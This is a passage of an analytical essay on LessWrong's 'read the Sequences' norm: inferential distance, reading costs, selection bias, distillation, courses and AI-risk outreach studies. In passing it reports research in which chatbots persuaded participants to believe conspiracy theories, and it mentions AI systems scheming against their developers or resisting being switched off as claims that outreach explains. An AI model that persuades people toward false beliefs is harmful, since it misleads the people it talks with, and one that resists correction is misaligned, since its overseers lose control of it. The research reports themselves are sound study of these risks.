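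In the 2012 discussion, however, some members did not separate standards of argument from conclusions. One noted that people reliably voted down mistakes about the core essays but not about metaethics or AI, and wanted more members to read the essays on those subjects so that they could vote down those mistakes too. Another, by contrast, was happy to vote down people who didn't understand that beliefs constrain expectations, but not people who merely disagreed with Yudkowsky's moral intuitions. The original poster had asked, at least half jokingly, for members to agree with the Sequences "in a horrifying manner". Readability is a good reason to expect critics to argue well, but not to expect them to agree about AI, since that is the question under discussion.

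### How far the comparison with a university holds

A student who has passed calculus has had a teacher, worked through exercises and taken an exam that someone else marked, while a person who has read the Sequences may have done none of this. One of Salamon's commenters contrasted LessWrong with Donald Knuth's multi-volume work on computer programming, which people have to work through carefully. Another explained that academics who say they have "read" such a book usually mean they took notes and did most of the exercises. If they only read the text, they say they "looked at" it.

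As a child, Yudkowsky read popular physics books and believed he knew that sound and light were waves. Later he came across the wave equation in Richard Feynman's lectures, thought about it on and off for three days, and realised that he had never had any idea what physicists meant by "wave".

Talking to someone doesn't always reveal the problem either. The day before Yudkowsky published his account of the 2002 chat, Robin Hanson had commented that the best way to aim an explanation is to get feedback from the intended audience, an advantage teachers often have. But Yudkowsky wrote in *Double Illusion of Transparency* that he had learned from the chat that instructors can get misleading feedback. He found out what his listener didn't know only when the man had to solve a problem with a definite answer, as students do in an exam.

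*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* reports a similar misjudgement in an experiment where native Mandarin speakers spoke Chinese to Americans who knew none. The speakers overestimated how much the Americans understood, even when they knew that the Americans had no Chinese. The Americans also greatly overestimated how well they had grasped the speakers' intentions. The effect may be smaller for readers of an essay, who at least share its language, but a feeling of having understood is clearly weak evidence of understanding.

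Examinations also let people skip a course they don't need. LessWrong accepts in principle that newcomers can absorb the ideas elsewhere, but its members disagree about how well this works, and without a test neither side can show who has learned enough. One member argued that most people who benefit from the idea that "the map is not the territory" have never read Alfred Korzybski, who wrote about it in 1931, and that people can learn most of what is in the Sequences from a forum's habits. Another answered that people can't learn everything this way, and that understanding the many-worlds interpretation, for instance, requires reading and mathematics.

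There is also little agreement on what to read. One EA Forum commenter preferred to recommend a list of books on similar topics. Another, who had read most of the books, said that they contained less than half of the ideas in the Sequences, and that the Sequences were still by far the best large thing to read for someone starting work on AI alignment. A third couldn't find a sequence about AI risk and suggested newer introductions by Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and others. The defender of the Sequences replied that the later essays return to alignment every two or three posts.

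The best answer to all this is that readers were meant to study with others. The essays first appeared with open comment sections, and one long-standing member recalls that harsh criticism was left up and that Yudkowsky replied to much of it. Salamon told newcomers to post their own thinking so that others could find the mistakes, and to find or start an in-person group. Reruns such as *[SEQ RERUN] Double Illusion of Transparency* gave readers another chance to discuss the essays, but one member said in 2012 that few people took part, and another found a post a day too much to digest, especially with an exam coming up.

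Reading groups have done better. One began in Berkeley on 5 September 2024 (*First Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group*, 2024) and held its 68th meeting on 3 February 2026, a rate of nearly one a week. According to *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #68 (Tuesday 2/3)* (Garrett, 2026), members read a few short pieces beforehand, which takes a newcomer between half an hour and an hour, and then discuss them in randomly chosen small groups. The organisers ask everyone to look for the weakest point in each essay, or for what it gets wrong. People who haven't done the reading can come, but they face an unspecified "punishment" and have to catch up during the evening.

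A reading group is reasonably close to a university seminar, which may not have an examination either. Someone who has to explain an essay to strangers is more likely to discover a mistake than someone reading alone, though a group of admirers can still agree on a misreading. Seattle Rationality & Friends, a weekly group that meets in a brewery, asks for no prior knowledge and summarises the readings for anyone who hasn't done them. Groups like these suit people who want to learn the material, but a critic who only wants to dispute one claim about AI has much less reason to attend every week for a year.

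## The view that required reading shuts out critics

Someone who disputes one claim about AI may reasonably resent being told to read a very long book. Opponents of the reading norm have at least five separate complaints: it takes critics too much time and effort, protects the essays from refutation, filters out readers who disagree, brings in subjects that have little to do with AI, and obscures familiar ideas with unfamiliar names. Some of these complaints have much better answers than others.

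### The cost to the critic

Finishing the 2015 book in forty hours requires a steady 250 words a minute. At that speed, someone with half an hour free each evening would finish it in eighty days. A critic who slows to 150 words a minute to check the reasoning needs about 67 hours for the book and 102 for the full run of posts. Typing "read the Sequences" takes the person recommending them four and a half seconds at forty words a minute, and the critic needs about 32,000 times as long to read the book, even at the faster speed.

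The rudest version of this complaint comes from an article on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki that sets out to debunk pseudoscience. Its writers counted more than 150 posts in the four "core sequences" alone, put their length at 300,000 to 450,000 words, and concluded that "You should try reading the sequences" was LessWrong for "fuck you". In 2012 a LessWrong member quoted the article on the forum and called the criticism "very appropriate".

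RationalWiki is a hostile source, and this estimate was probably too high. Its writers assumed 2,000 to 3,000 words a post, but the 702 posts in the full run average about 1,300. At that length, 150 posts would take about thirteen hours. One LessWrong member complained that RationalWiki's writers treat the mainstream academic position as correct and anyone who departs from it as a crank. Others defended RationalWiki, and one suggested that LessWrong might look just as ideological to RationalWiki's contributors. A bias like this matters more when the writers call an idea fringe than when they complain about length, which anyone can check.

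The member who quoted the gibe had read only about a fifth of the Sequences, yet recognised all the ideas people referred to on the site. If that is typical, a newcomer could follow most discussions after reading the book for eight hours. Someone replied that the member should read the other 80 percent.

The best answer to the complaint about time is that the comparison leaves out the time Yudkowsky spent writing. The explanation already exists, and a critic who ignores it is asking a stranger to write it again. This answer is strongest when the critic is sent a link to the relevant essay, since an average post takes about five minutes to read. A critic who is sent to the whole collection must first find which of several hundred essays contains the answer.

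Well-prepared readers, such as academics from a neighbouring field, also lose the most time to explanations they don't need. One member found the essays cumbersome because Yudkowsky "assumes a pretty large inferential gap" for each new concept, when a sentence or two would often have been enough.

### Protection from refutation

Objectors also think the norm lets defenders dismiss every critic. Defenders can tell a critic who hasn't read the essays to read them, and if the critic still disagrees afterward, they can say the critic didn't understand. One LessWrong member, working through a checklist for identifying cults, wrote that people on the forum often considered readers who still disagreed too stupid to understand the Sequences, but gave no figures. Another, who also gave no figures, flatly denied this, saying that nobody had ever claimed the Sequences were infallible and that intelligent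 disagreement was generally well received.

Dismissing every reader who disagrees conflicts with probability theory if agreement still counts as evidence. Suppose a community member is 70 percent confident that an argument is sound. She expects 80 percent of careful readers to agree with it if it is sound, and 50 percent if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, her confidence should fall to about 48 percent (0.14 divided by 0.29) when a careful reader disagrees, and rise to about 79 percent when one agrees. If she decides instead that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood, her confidence stays at 70 percent after a disagreement. But then it can't rise after an agreement either, because her current confidence must equal the average confidence she expects to have later. Yudkowsky explains this rule in his essay "Conservation of Expected Evidence", so by his own standards a community can't count converts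 as evidence while ignoring people who read the same essays and rejected them.

Even sympathetic readers can be told that they may not understand the essays. In September 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran SIAI, published *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, a list of academic work that overlaps with the essays. Yudkowsky replied that he still wasn't sure Muehlhauser quite understood the essays on metaethics. He blamed the essays, which he thought had "basically failed at exposition anyway". He also said he couldn't point to anything that made the same case in more academic language, so a critic of his metaethics had nothing clearer to read.

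In the same discussion, members argued about when a philosophical question counts as settled. One said he preferred to go by the majority view among informed people who also have an IQ above 130 and "one-box" in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. Yudkowsky favours one-boxing, but most specialists in decision theory give the other answer. This rule would therefore exclude most of them because they disagree.

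In defence of the norm, some critics do misunderstand, and it is fair to tell them so if one can show where. One member advised people who couldn't evaluate Yudkowsky's claims to "level up first", just as the member accepted being unable to judge physics research. This is sensible advice for someone with time, but the person who received it asked what politicians should do when they have to decide now whether to fund an AI project. There is also some evidence that argument works on LessWrong. A 2021 copy of RationalWiki's article *LessWrong* says it is "not uncommon" to see someone there change their mind when confronted with a good argument. Because RationalWiki is hostile to the site, this concession carries more weight than the forum's own assurances.

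Checks by outsiders would make it harder for any group to dismiss its critics. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations. Because the sample was so small, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and Navaie classified the papers alone. The result suggests that outside checks are uncommon in alignment research, but it doesn't suggest that the reading norm is the reason.

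### Who finishes the essays

Suppose that 1,000 people start the Sequences, half of them sympathetic and half sceptical. If 30 percent of the sympathetic readers finish but only 5 percent of the sceptical ones do, 150 of the 175 people who finish (86 percent) will be sympathetic. Reading the essays will seem to make people agree with them, although nobody has changed their mind. The figures are invented, but this kind of selection is common because people seldom finish long books that annoy them. RationalWiki's writers also suspect that people who have struggled through the essays decide that the essays must have been worth the effort.

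Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe something similar in the wider field in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and ends up working on AI risk. This explains how like-minded people could accumulate, but measuring selection would also require information about the students who read the same book and left.

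Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, comparing AI safety with AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as bias. About 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two. But ethics researchers collaborated within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did (68.2 percent of their collaborations, against 73.5 percent), and they have no equivalent of the Sequences. Academic fields evidently become separate even without a reading norm. The study also left out preprints, and it measured co-authorship, not whether researchers answered each other's objections.

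Some academics also stayed out of the debate by choice. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much AI safety work, says many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with drawing them into the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Academics who thought this had no reason to criticise the arguments at length, whether or not they were told to read the Sequences first.

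*From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how people discuss AI risk on LessWrong, calls the moderators' review of first contributions "a form of gatekeeping". However, the study uses the term for a process that deters low-effort posts. Few people who object to required reading would mind that, because their complaint is about losing good critics.

The best reply to the selection argument is that every demanding subject has this problem. Most people who finish a theology degree probably believed in God when they started, but that has no bearing on whether God exists. Selection makes agreement among readers weak evidence for the essays, but it isn't evidence against them. It also doesn't remove everyone who disagrees. Someone who had been involved with LessWrong for about eleven years made a video about its faults and posted it to SneerClub, a forum that exists to mock the community. In the accompanying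 post, *I made a long (1h48m) video about issues with LessWrong*, they complain that most of the Sequences are about the community leaders' "pet topics" rather than rationality.

### Quantum mechanics and dated psychology

A person who asks whether an AI system would resist correction, and is told to read the Sequences, will find essays on quantum mechanics and personal identity that don't answer the question. In them, Yudkowsky argues that physics has no individual particles, so a person can't remain the same person by keeping the same atoms.

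LessWrong members have disputed the physics for years. One said that Yudkowsky had stopped learning quantum mechanics before he got to density matrices, a standard tool for describing systems when an observer has incomplete information, and that his conclusions therefore rested on metaphysical assumptions. Another, also self-taught, thought Yudkowsky had about three-quarters of the basics right and that the main problem was what he left out. A third member asked about the essays on a physics site. Ron Maimon, who had a good reputation there, skimmed most of them and found no glaring errors, but he thought the amount of text was "not commensurate with the amount of insight". Maimon himself liked to describe quantum physics in many-worlds terms, so he was less likely to object than some other reviewers.

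Most readers can't settle this dispute. One member could usually agree or disagree with Yudkowsky's essays and explain why, but didn't feel qualified to judge the ones on physics and so couldn't treat them as strong evidence of anything. For such a reader, the physics essays add many hours of required reading without making Yudkowsky's views on AI easier to assess.

Yudkowsky also proposed using many-worlds to sort people. He listed it with atheism as a "slam-dunk", and suggested asking a thousand economists whether they had a strong opinion on it, then checking whether those who said yes to many-worlds viewed the economy differently from the rest. Anyone who applied this test to critics of AI risk would mark down a physicist for favouring another interpretation of quantum mechanics, before hearing the physicist's arguments about AI.

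The usual defence is that the physics was only a case study in reasoning. One member objected that a classical computer could simulate a world without quantum mechanics, where a simulated Yudkowsky could write the same essays on rationality and leave out the physics. Someone replied that any example could be left out in the same way, including one about banana custard stands. The objector then made the stronger point that the physics has caused so much controversy that it distracts from its intended lesson, and that almost any other example would have worked better.

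Another problem is that Yudkowsky wrote the psychology essays before the replication crisis, in which researchers repeated many published experiments and failed to get the same results. According to a later account on the EA Forum, the crisis put much of the Sequences into question. Its author recalls that rationalists began to talk less about priming, the supposed influence of small cues on later behaviour, and more about how to spot a badly designed study. That was a good response, but a newcomer who reads "Priming and Contamination" may not know about it.

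One of RationalWiki's suggested alternatives, *Thinking, Fast and Slow* by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, has the same problem because it also relies on priming experiments. It is also an incomplete substitute, since Muehlhauser estimated that it contained about 30 percent of the core Sequences.

Defenders can point out that mistakes about priming or many-worlds don't weaken the argument about AI, because it doesn't depend on either. For the same reason, critics of that argument can skip the material on both topics.

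### New names for old ideas

The best evidence that the Sequences rename existing ideas comes from Muehlhauser, an admirer. He wrote that the "close agreement" between Yudkowsky's essays and academic work was hard to see because Yudkowsky cited little and worked out much of philosophy for himself. Muehlhauser traced the essays on evolution and Bayes's theorem to standard textbooks, and "belief in belief" to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He also noted that many of Yudkowsky's points about machine ethics and rapidly self-improving AI had appeared in earlier writings, only some of which Yudkowsky had cited.

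Muehlhauser's most striking example is from decision theory. He reported that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already arrived at much the same method as Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory". Both start from a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and add a point for the agent's decision process, which Spohn calls an "intention node" and Yudkowsky calls a "logical node". Someone who searched for either term could easily miss the other literature, and Muehlhauser said that people on LessWrong had discussed Yudkowsky's theory for years before anyone noticed Spohn.

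RationalWiki's writers add that "the fallacy of gray" is what logicians call the continuum fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a distinction because it has no sharp boundary. Their summary of the Sequences is that "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." Muehlhauser's list gives some support to the claim that the good parts are not original, though he thought highly of the original parts.

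New names for existing ideas make them harder to criticise. Philosophers have published many objections to compatibilism, but a newcomer who knows it only as "Requiredism" can't look them up. A commenter called Thrasymachus searched the essays on free will and found no discussion of the common objections or of any philosopher who held the opposite view. Another commenter told Yudkowsky that people who disagree with his philosophy shouldn't have to "reinvent the philosophical wheel" to criticise it.

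The complaint has persisted. According to the EA Forum's summary of *Asterisk Mag 08*, an essay by Sheon Han warns that the rationalist blogs risk stagnation, partly because of "insular jargon". Transformer reports a related complaint among researchers who study how computers process language. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, pay little attention to mainstream academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods.

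Yudkowsky replied to Muehlhauser that one can find a conclusion resembling almost anything in philosophy because the field is so varied, and that most of the substance lies in the arguments and the exact form of the conclusion. Another commenter supported him with the example of Spohn, saying that Spohn had not thought of a decision as the output of an algorithm and so couldn't give a good argument for cooperating in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other. If so, the different names partly reflect a real difference. In response, Muehlhauser added a note that most of the content of the Sequences was probably original.

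A private vocabulary can also help the people who share it. A LessWrong member argues in aog's Shortform that small intellectual scenes produce ideas that look odd to outsiders but make sense within a shared framework, and that this probably makes new discoveries more likely. That is a good reason for researchers to develop their own terms, but it doesn't justify expecting critics to learn them when older terms would do.

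Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did agree that people introducing LessWrong should cite academic sources as much as possible for subjects such as cognitive bias. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't want to appear to have invented them. When people told Muehlhauser that LessWrong's views were parochial and weird, he would name the mainstream work behind five of those views in a row, and they would seem embarrassed and ask him for things to read. His list could be just as useful to a critic, who can point to a textbook on probability or a standard work on bias when told to read the Sequences.

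## The view that the explainer owes newcomers a shorter path

People who hold the third view think the person making a claim should do most of the work of explaining it, whereas defenders and critics of the reading norm mostly argue about how much work a newcomer should have to do. They agree that AI risk is hard to discuss without background. But the original post on inferential distance advised speakers to start from what their audience accepts and warned them against even hinting at a large gap. On this reading, someone who answers a question about AI with a link to several hundred essays has recognized that the listener lacks background but left them to acquire it alone.

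### Aiming below the audience

In *Explainers Shoot High. Aim Low!*, also from October 2007, Yudkowsky argued that explainers overshoot by several grades of expertise because their words help much less than they think. His rule of thumb was that they should aim several grades below the people they want to reach. He had meant his introduction to Bayes's theorem for children in elementary school, but it brought him fan mail from confused undergraduates in statistics classes, journalists, and professors in other fields. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle told him a similar story. Merkle had written a paper for academics outside his field, or even reporters, and it became one of his most popular within the field.

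Yudkowsky later found his attempt at a school text rather silly. It assumed that readers knew what a probability was, gave at most one example of each idea and set no homework. A commenter quoted one of its problems, in which 1 percent of women screened routinely at forty have breast cancer, 80 percent of those with cancer test positive, and 9.6 percent of those without it also test positive. Among 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, and about 95 of the other 990 do too, so a woman with a positive result has roughly an 8 percent chance of having cancer. Yudkowsky answered that he would have had no trouble following it at seven. He had allowed for other children being worse at mathematics, but had "vastly underadjusted". Another commenter told him that he was exceptional, and that the problem was harder than anything in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American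 college entrance test.

This is weak evidence for the rule. Fan mail comes from people the text helped, and Yudkowsky had also received about as many complaints that it was too long as that it was too short. He described Merkle's paper as Merkle's most cited work, but a reader who tried to identify it settled on one that ranked eighth.

The complaints about length suggest that no single text suits everyone. Yudkowsky's introduction eventually carried a notice telling people to read a newer guide instead. According to *Back to Basics* (2018), that guide asks readers about their background and adjusts the explanation to fit. This path can be short because it leaves out what the reader already knows. With a 90 percent chance of following each of the seven steps in the earlier AI argument, a listener who needs all seven gets to the end 48 percent of the time. If the speaker finds out that the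 listener already knows four and explains only the other three, the figure rises to 73 percent.

### Why the explainer should pay

The comparison with a university assumes that the field has something like a textbook. *No, you need to write clearer*, a 2023 post addressed to alignment researchers, argues that it doesn't. Biologists share a basic framework, so they can tell a creationist to read a textbook. Alignment researchers often follow incompatible approaches, and the post notes that many of those who disagree have read the same Sequences. It therefore puts the burden of clarity on the writer every time, and advises writing down the steps that clever people skip and explaining each concept in several ways.

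The author later conceded that the post was unclear in places, and that clarity matters less in small groups that already share assumptions. Another difficulty is that researchers can disagree about how to align an AI system and still share ideas that a newcomer lacks, such as the orthogonality thesis. The lack of a textbook makes it harder to say what newcomers should read, but it doesn't mean they have nothing to learn.

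*Authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* (2025) compares a confusing author to someone who gives bad directions to the library and then blames the visitor for ending up at the post office. The comparison works well for a newcomer who wants to understand, but a critic who doubts that there is a sound argument to find has even less reason to struggle through a confusing explanation.

A shorter path can also save time overall. If a writer spends 100 hours on an explanation that saves each reader five hours, twenty readers are enough to make up for the time spent, and a forum can link to the result for years. The same page would spare experienced members from repeating themselves. However, the writer does all of the work, and a researcher whose colleagues already understand the research may see little reason to write an explanation.

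### Distillation

*Call For Distillers*, a LessWrong post from 2022, proposed to solve this by dividing the labour. Distillation means rewriting long or difficult arguments so that newcomers can follow them sooner. The post's author had recently spent about two months turning some rough mathematics into an explanation, and still didn't think it was very good. A specialist could do this instead, working alone on published research or joining a research team. The distiller would find new examples, extract the intuitive story behind an argument and explain why anyone should care about it. One of the skills the post lists is doing "most of the work of crossing the communication gap yourself", so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to.

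The idea caught on, with contests and training programmes, but the results were uneven. A later reviewer on the same page wrote that some distillations were great but many were "kinda meh", and that they had begun to flinch at seeing "distillation" in a title. People often write distillations to teach themselves a subject, so many of the writers were beginners. A commenter on *How to get people to produce more great exposition?* wrote that most of the distillation on the forum, including a fair amount of their own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people".

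This is a problem for the third view, because if good explanations are rare and take unusual skill, telling every speaker to give one will mostly produce bad ones. But the original post asked for people who would specialise, which contests don't create.

The main shortcut through the Sequences is the 2022 selection of fifty essays. LessWrong presents it in six parts and estimates that it takes eight hours to read, a fifth of the time needed for the 2015 book. One reader who had spent months in Berkeley among people who quote the essays still found plenty of new material in the selection. The reading time doesn't measure how many people finish or what they can do afterwards. The selection is also mainly an introduction to good reasoning, not to the argument about AI.

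Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) deals with AI directly and in a single volume, but it is long and fairly academic. A podcast can introduce the same subject in an hour or two. Sales and downloads measure how many people such works reach, but not how many steps of the argument each person followed.

### Courses

An introductory course gives newcomers a short reading list and other people to discuss it with. The largest provider in AI safety is BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit. According to its *Who we are*, more than 2,000 people have graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. Its *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* takes three hours a day, or fifteen hours in total, which is close to the sixteen hours of reading that a LessWrong moderator prescribed in 2023.

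The best figures on outcomes come from the organisers of the 2022 alignment course, who later followed up its participants. They received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent £440 per student. They estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when the course began, and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time by 2024. Of the additional 105 people, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and the organisers believed that most of them would have done something else without the course. If all 20 entered the field because of the course, it cost about £7,500 for each of them.

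These numbers describe careers, so they don't show whether participants understood the argument or whether sceptics got a fair hearing. Someone who found the case for AI risk unconvincing would look like a failure. There was no comparison group of similar applicants who didn't take the course. The organisers also admit that in 2022 they had no idea whether people were doing the readings, so they can't credit the readings with the result.

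Records are better for later courses. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67 percent of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71 percent on the previous course, and thought an extra week of material might be the reason. Half of the participants completed a project, and reviewers rated 56 percent of the submitted projects as high-quality, so about 28 percent of participants produced a high-quality project. A project is better evidence of understanding than attendance, though someone can do a good technical project without forming a view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

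### The 2025 book and an hour at Harvard

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI risk for the general public. An online supplement covers questions and objections in more depth. This arrangement follows the third view fairly closely, since readers get a complete argument first and can then choose which parts to pursue.

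On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the book at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The audience had the last 13 minutes. At 150 words a minute, the opening talk would be about 1,950 words long, or fewer than 280 words for each of the seven steps described earlier.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered surveys both before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change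 their answer. Most of the change came from people who knew little about the subject.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Ten experts are too few to support much of a conclusion, and only two of them moved. Still, the general pattern is what one would expect if a short explanation supplies steps that newcomers lack, or if newcomers are easier to impress because they don't know the objections. People's estimates had little to do with their familiarity with the subject before the event, but afterwards the less familiar people gave higher estimates.

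Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs with a sense of greater clarity. It could equally be a feeling of understanding like the one the Americans had when listening to Mandarin in the experiment described earlier. Survey respondents weren't asked to explain why a machine might resist correction.

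The study had no control group, and one of the two researchers was promoting his own book. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection and the possibility that people felt pressure to report higher estimates. They surveyed people immediately after the event, so the results don't show whether the change lasted.

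### Briefing lawmakers

The clearest attempt to apply the idea of inferential distance outside LessWrong was made in the British parliaments. From late 2024 to May 2025, García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, typically for 45 minutes. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* opens its section on pitching with Yudkowsky's advice to take two or more steps back. She estimated that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Their staff were too busy to research the subject, so a long reading list would have been useless.

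She replaced jargon with plain descriptions and explained how AI systems work before saying that one might scheme against its developers. She also asked questions. One parliamentarian was sure that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. A belief like this often lies behind a vague "that won't happen", and a speaker with a fixed script may never discover it. Others assumed that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, the same obstacle as in step 2 of the earlier example. In conversation, the briefer can address that assumption as soon as it comes up.

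García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings and ControlAI's campaign had more than 100 supporters. One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly supported the campaign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and estimated that about 48.5 percent of politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote this assessment, and they declare the conflict of interest.

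A better explanation might account for the rise from a third to nearly a half, but García Martínez also reports that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, lawmakers found it easier to join because trusted colleagues had done so. Existing supporters made introductions, constituents sent emails, and sexualised deepfakes put AI in the news. Some politicians signed without a meeting.

A signature also commits a lawmaker to only part of the argument. The campaign statement says that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company leaders have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and that superintelligent systems would compromise security. It calls for the UK to regulate the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign it out of respect for the experts without knowing why an AI system would resist being switched off. The briefings encourage this to some extent. García Martínez advises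 against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner lacks the authority to make that case alone. She shows lawmakers the list of experts who signed a similar statement in 2023 and watches them take in the names before explaining what worries those experts.

Relying on experts doesn't reduce inferential distance, because the listener accepts the conclusion without following the steps. It is still a sensible way for a busy person to form a view, and lawmakers do it on most subjects. But García Martínez says that lawmakers must be able to explain the issue in their own words, and can't just say "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." That ability would be a much better measure of the briefings than signatures. Parliamentary records are public, so a researcher could check which reasons the supporters give when they speak about AI, and whether they answer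 objections.

### Experiments with short arguments

Single articles and videos can raise concern about AI, at least immediately afterward. In *Effective AI Outreach*, participants in a pilot spent an average of three minutes on educational material, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. But people who are asked whether they have become more concerned can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. *AI x-risk in the news* describes a somewhat better method, in which people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing one item. An item from *The Economist* raised the median by more than 2.5 points. The writers suggest that trust in the source may explain this, in which case the arguments may have mattered less than the publication's reputation.

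Sampling is another problem. *Paper summary* describes a study of American and Dutch audiences by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory. A commenter there warned against generalising from unadjusted samples on Prolific, a survey recruitment site, because its users are unusually liberal and educated.

A randomised experiment gave less encouraging results. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, was the baseline. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, including "We can always just turn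 off our AIs if they behave badly". Field found no significant effect. With about 28 people in each group, he would probably have missed a small effect, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that one good passage will transform an expert's opinion.

Even when a short message about existential risk works, one about another subject may work better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most. A campaigner might reasonably switch to those subjects, but an explainer can't, because worrying about jobs doesn't help a listener understand why an AI system might resist correction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants,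 which found no support for some critics' worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

### Chatbots as explainers

A chatbot can do much of what the 2007 post asked of speakers. It can find out what someone already accepts, go back as many steps as necessary and answer the same beginner's question as often as people ask it. The most useful experiments so far have tested which parts of a conversation change people's minds about conspiracy theories.

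*Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy beliefs. One version had instructions to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive. It used about half as many words per conversation as the standard version (588 against 1,226) and made about a third fewer claims, yet it very probably kept at least half of the effect. So did every other variant except the one with the facts removed. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect, and belief still fell by about 9 points.

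This supports the third view, because it suggests that an explainer can cut many words and be candid about the purpose, as long as the evidence stays in. It is uncertain how far this applies to AI risk. A conspiracy theory often depends on claims about the past that a chatbot can check, such as what a document says. Much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and some of its steps, such as the claim that a system's skill does not determine its goal, depend more on reasoning than on fact.

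### Persuading without giving reasons

The main objection to all these shortcuts is that people may accept the conclusion without learning the reasons for it. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows how serious this objection is. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots that argued for the conspiracy could also persuade people. The researchers afterwards told participants about any deception and had the chatbot correct its false claims. A rise in concern after a short explanation of AI risk is therefore no evidence that the explanation was sound.

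Concern without reasons may also be fragile. According to lgonza, when ControlAI began its campaign, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Lieu had once called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced systems. A year later, in Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on them, and asked which danger a law was supposed to prevent. A good explanation should have answered that question, though he may have heard the full argument and rejected it, and industry lobbyists were active in Washington at the time.

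Researchers could test for this. *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (Rogers and Shulman, 2025) discusses nine experiments in which nearly 6,700 people read explanations of scientific phenomena. Some explanations were complete and others were circular, and each came in plain language or in jargon. A similar experiment on AI risk could give some readers all seven steps and others a version without step 5. If both groups became equally worried and the second group didn't notice the gap, the reasoning at that step did not persuade them.

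People who prefer the long route would need to take the same test. One LessWrong member asks people at meetups to write down Bayes's theorem, which Yudkowsky mentions constantly in the Sequences, and reported that fewer than half can.

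## Whether people underestimate how much an explanation must cover

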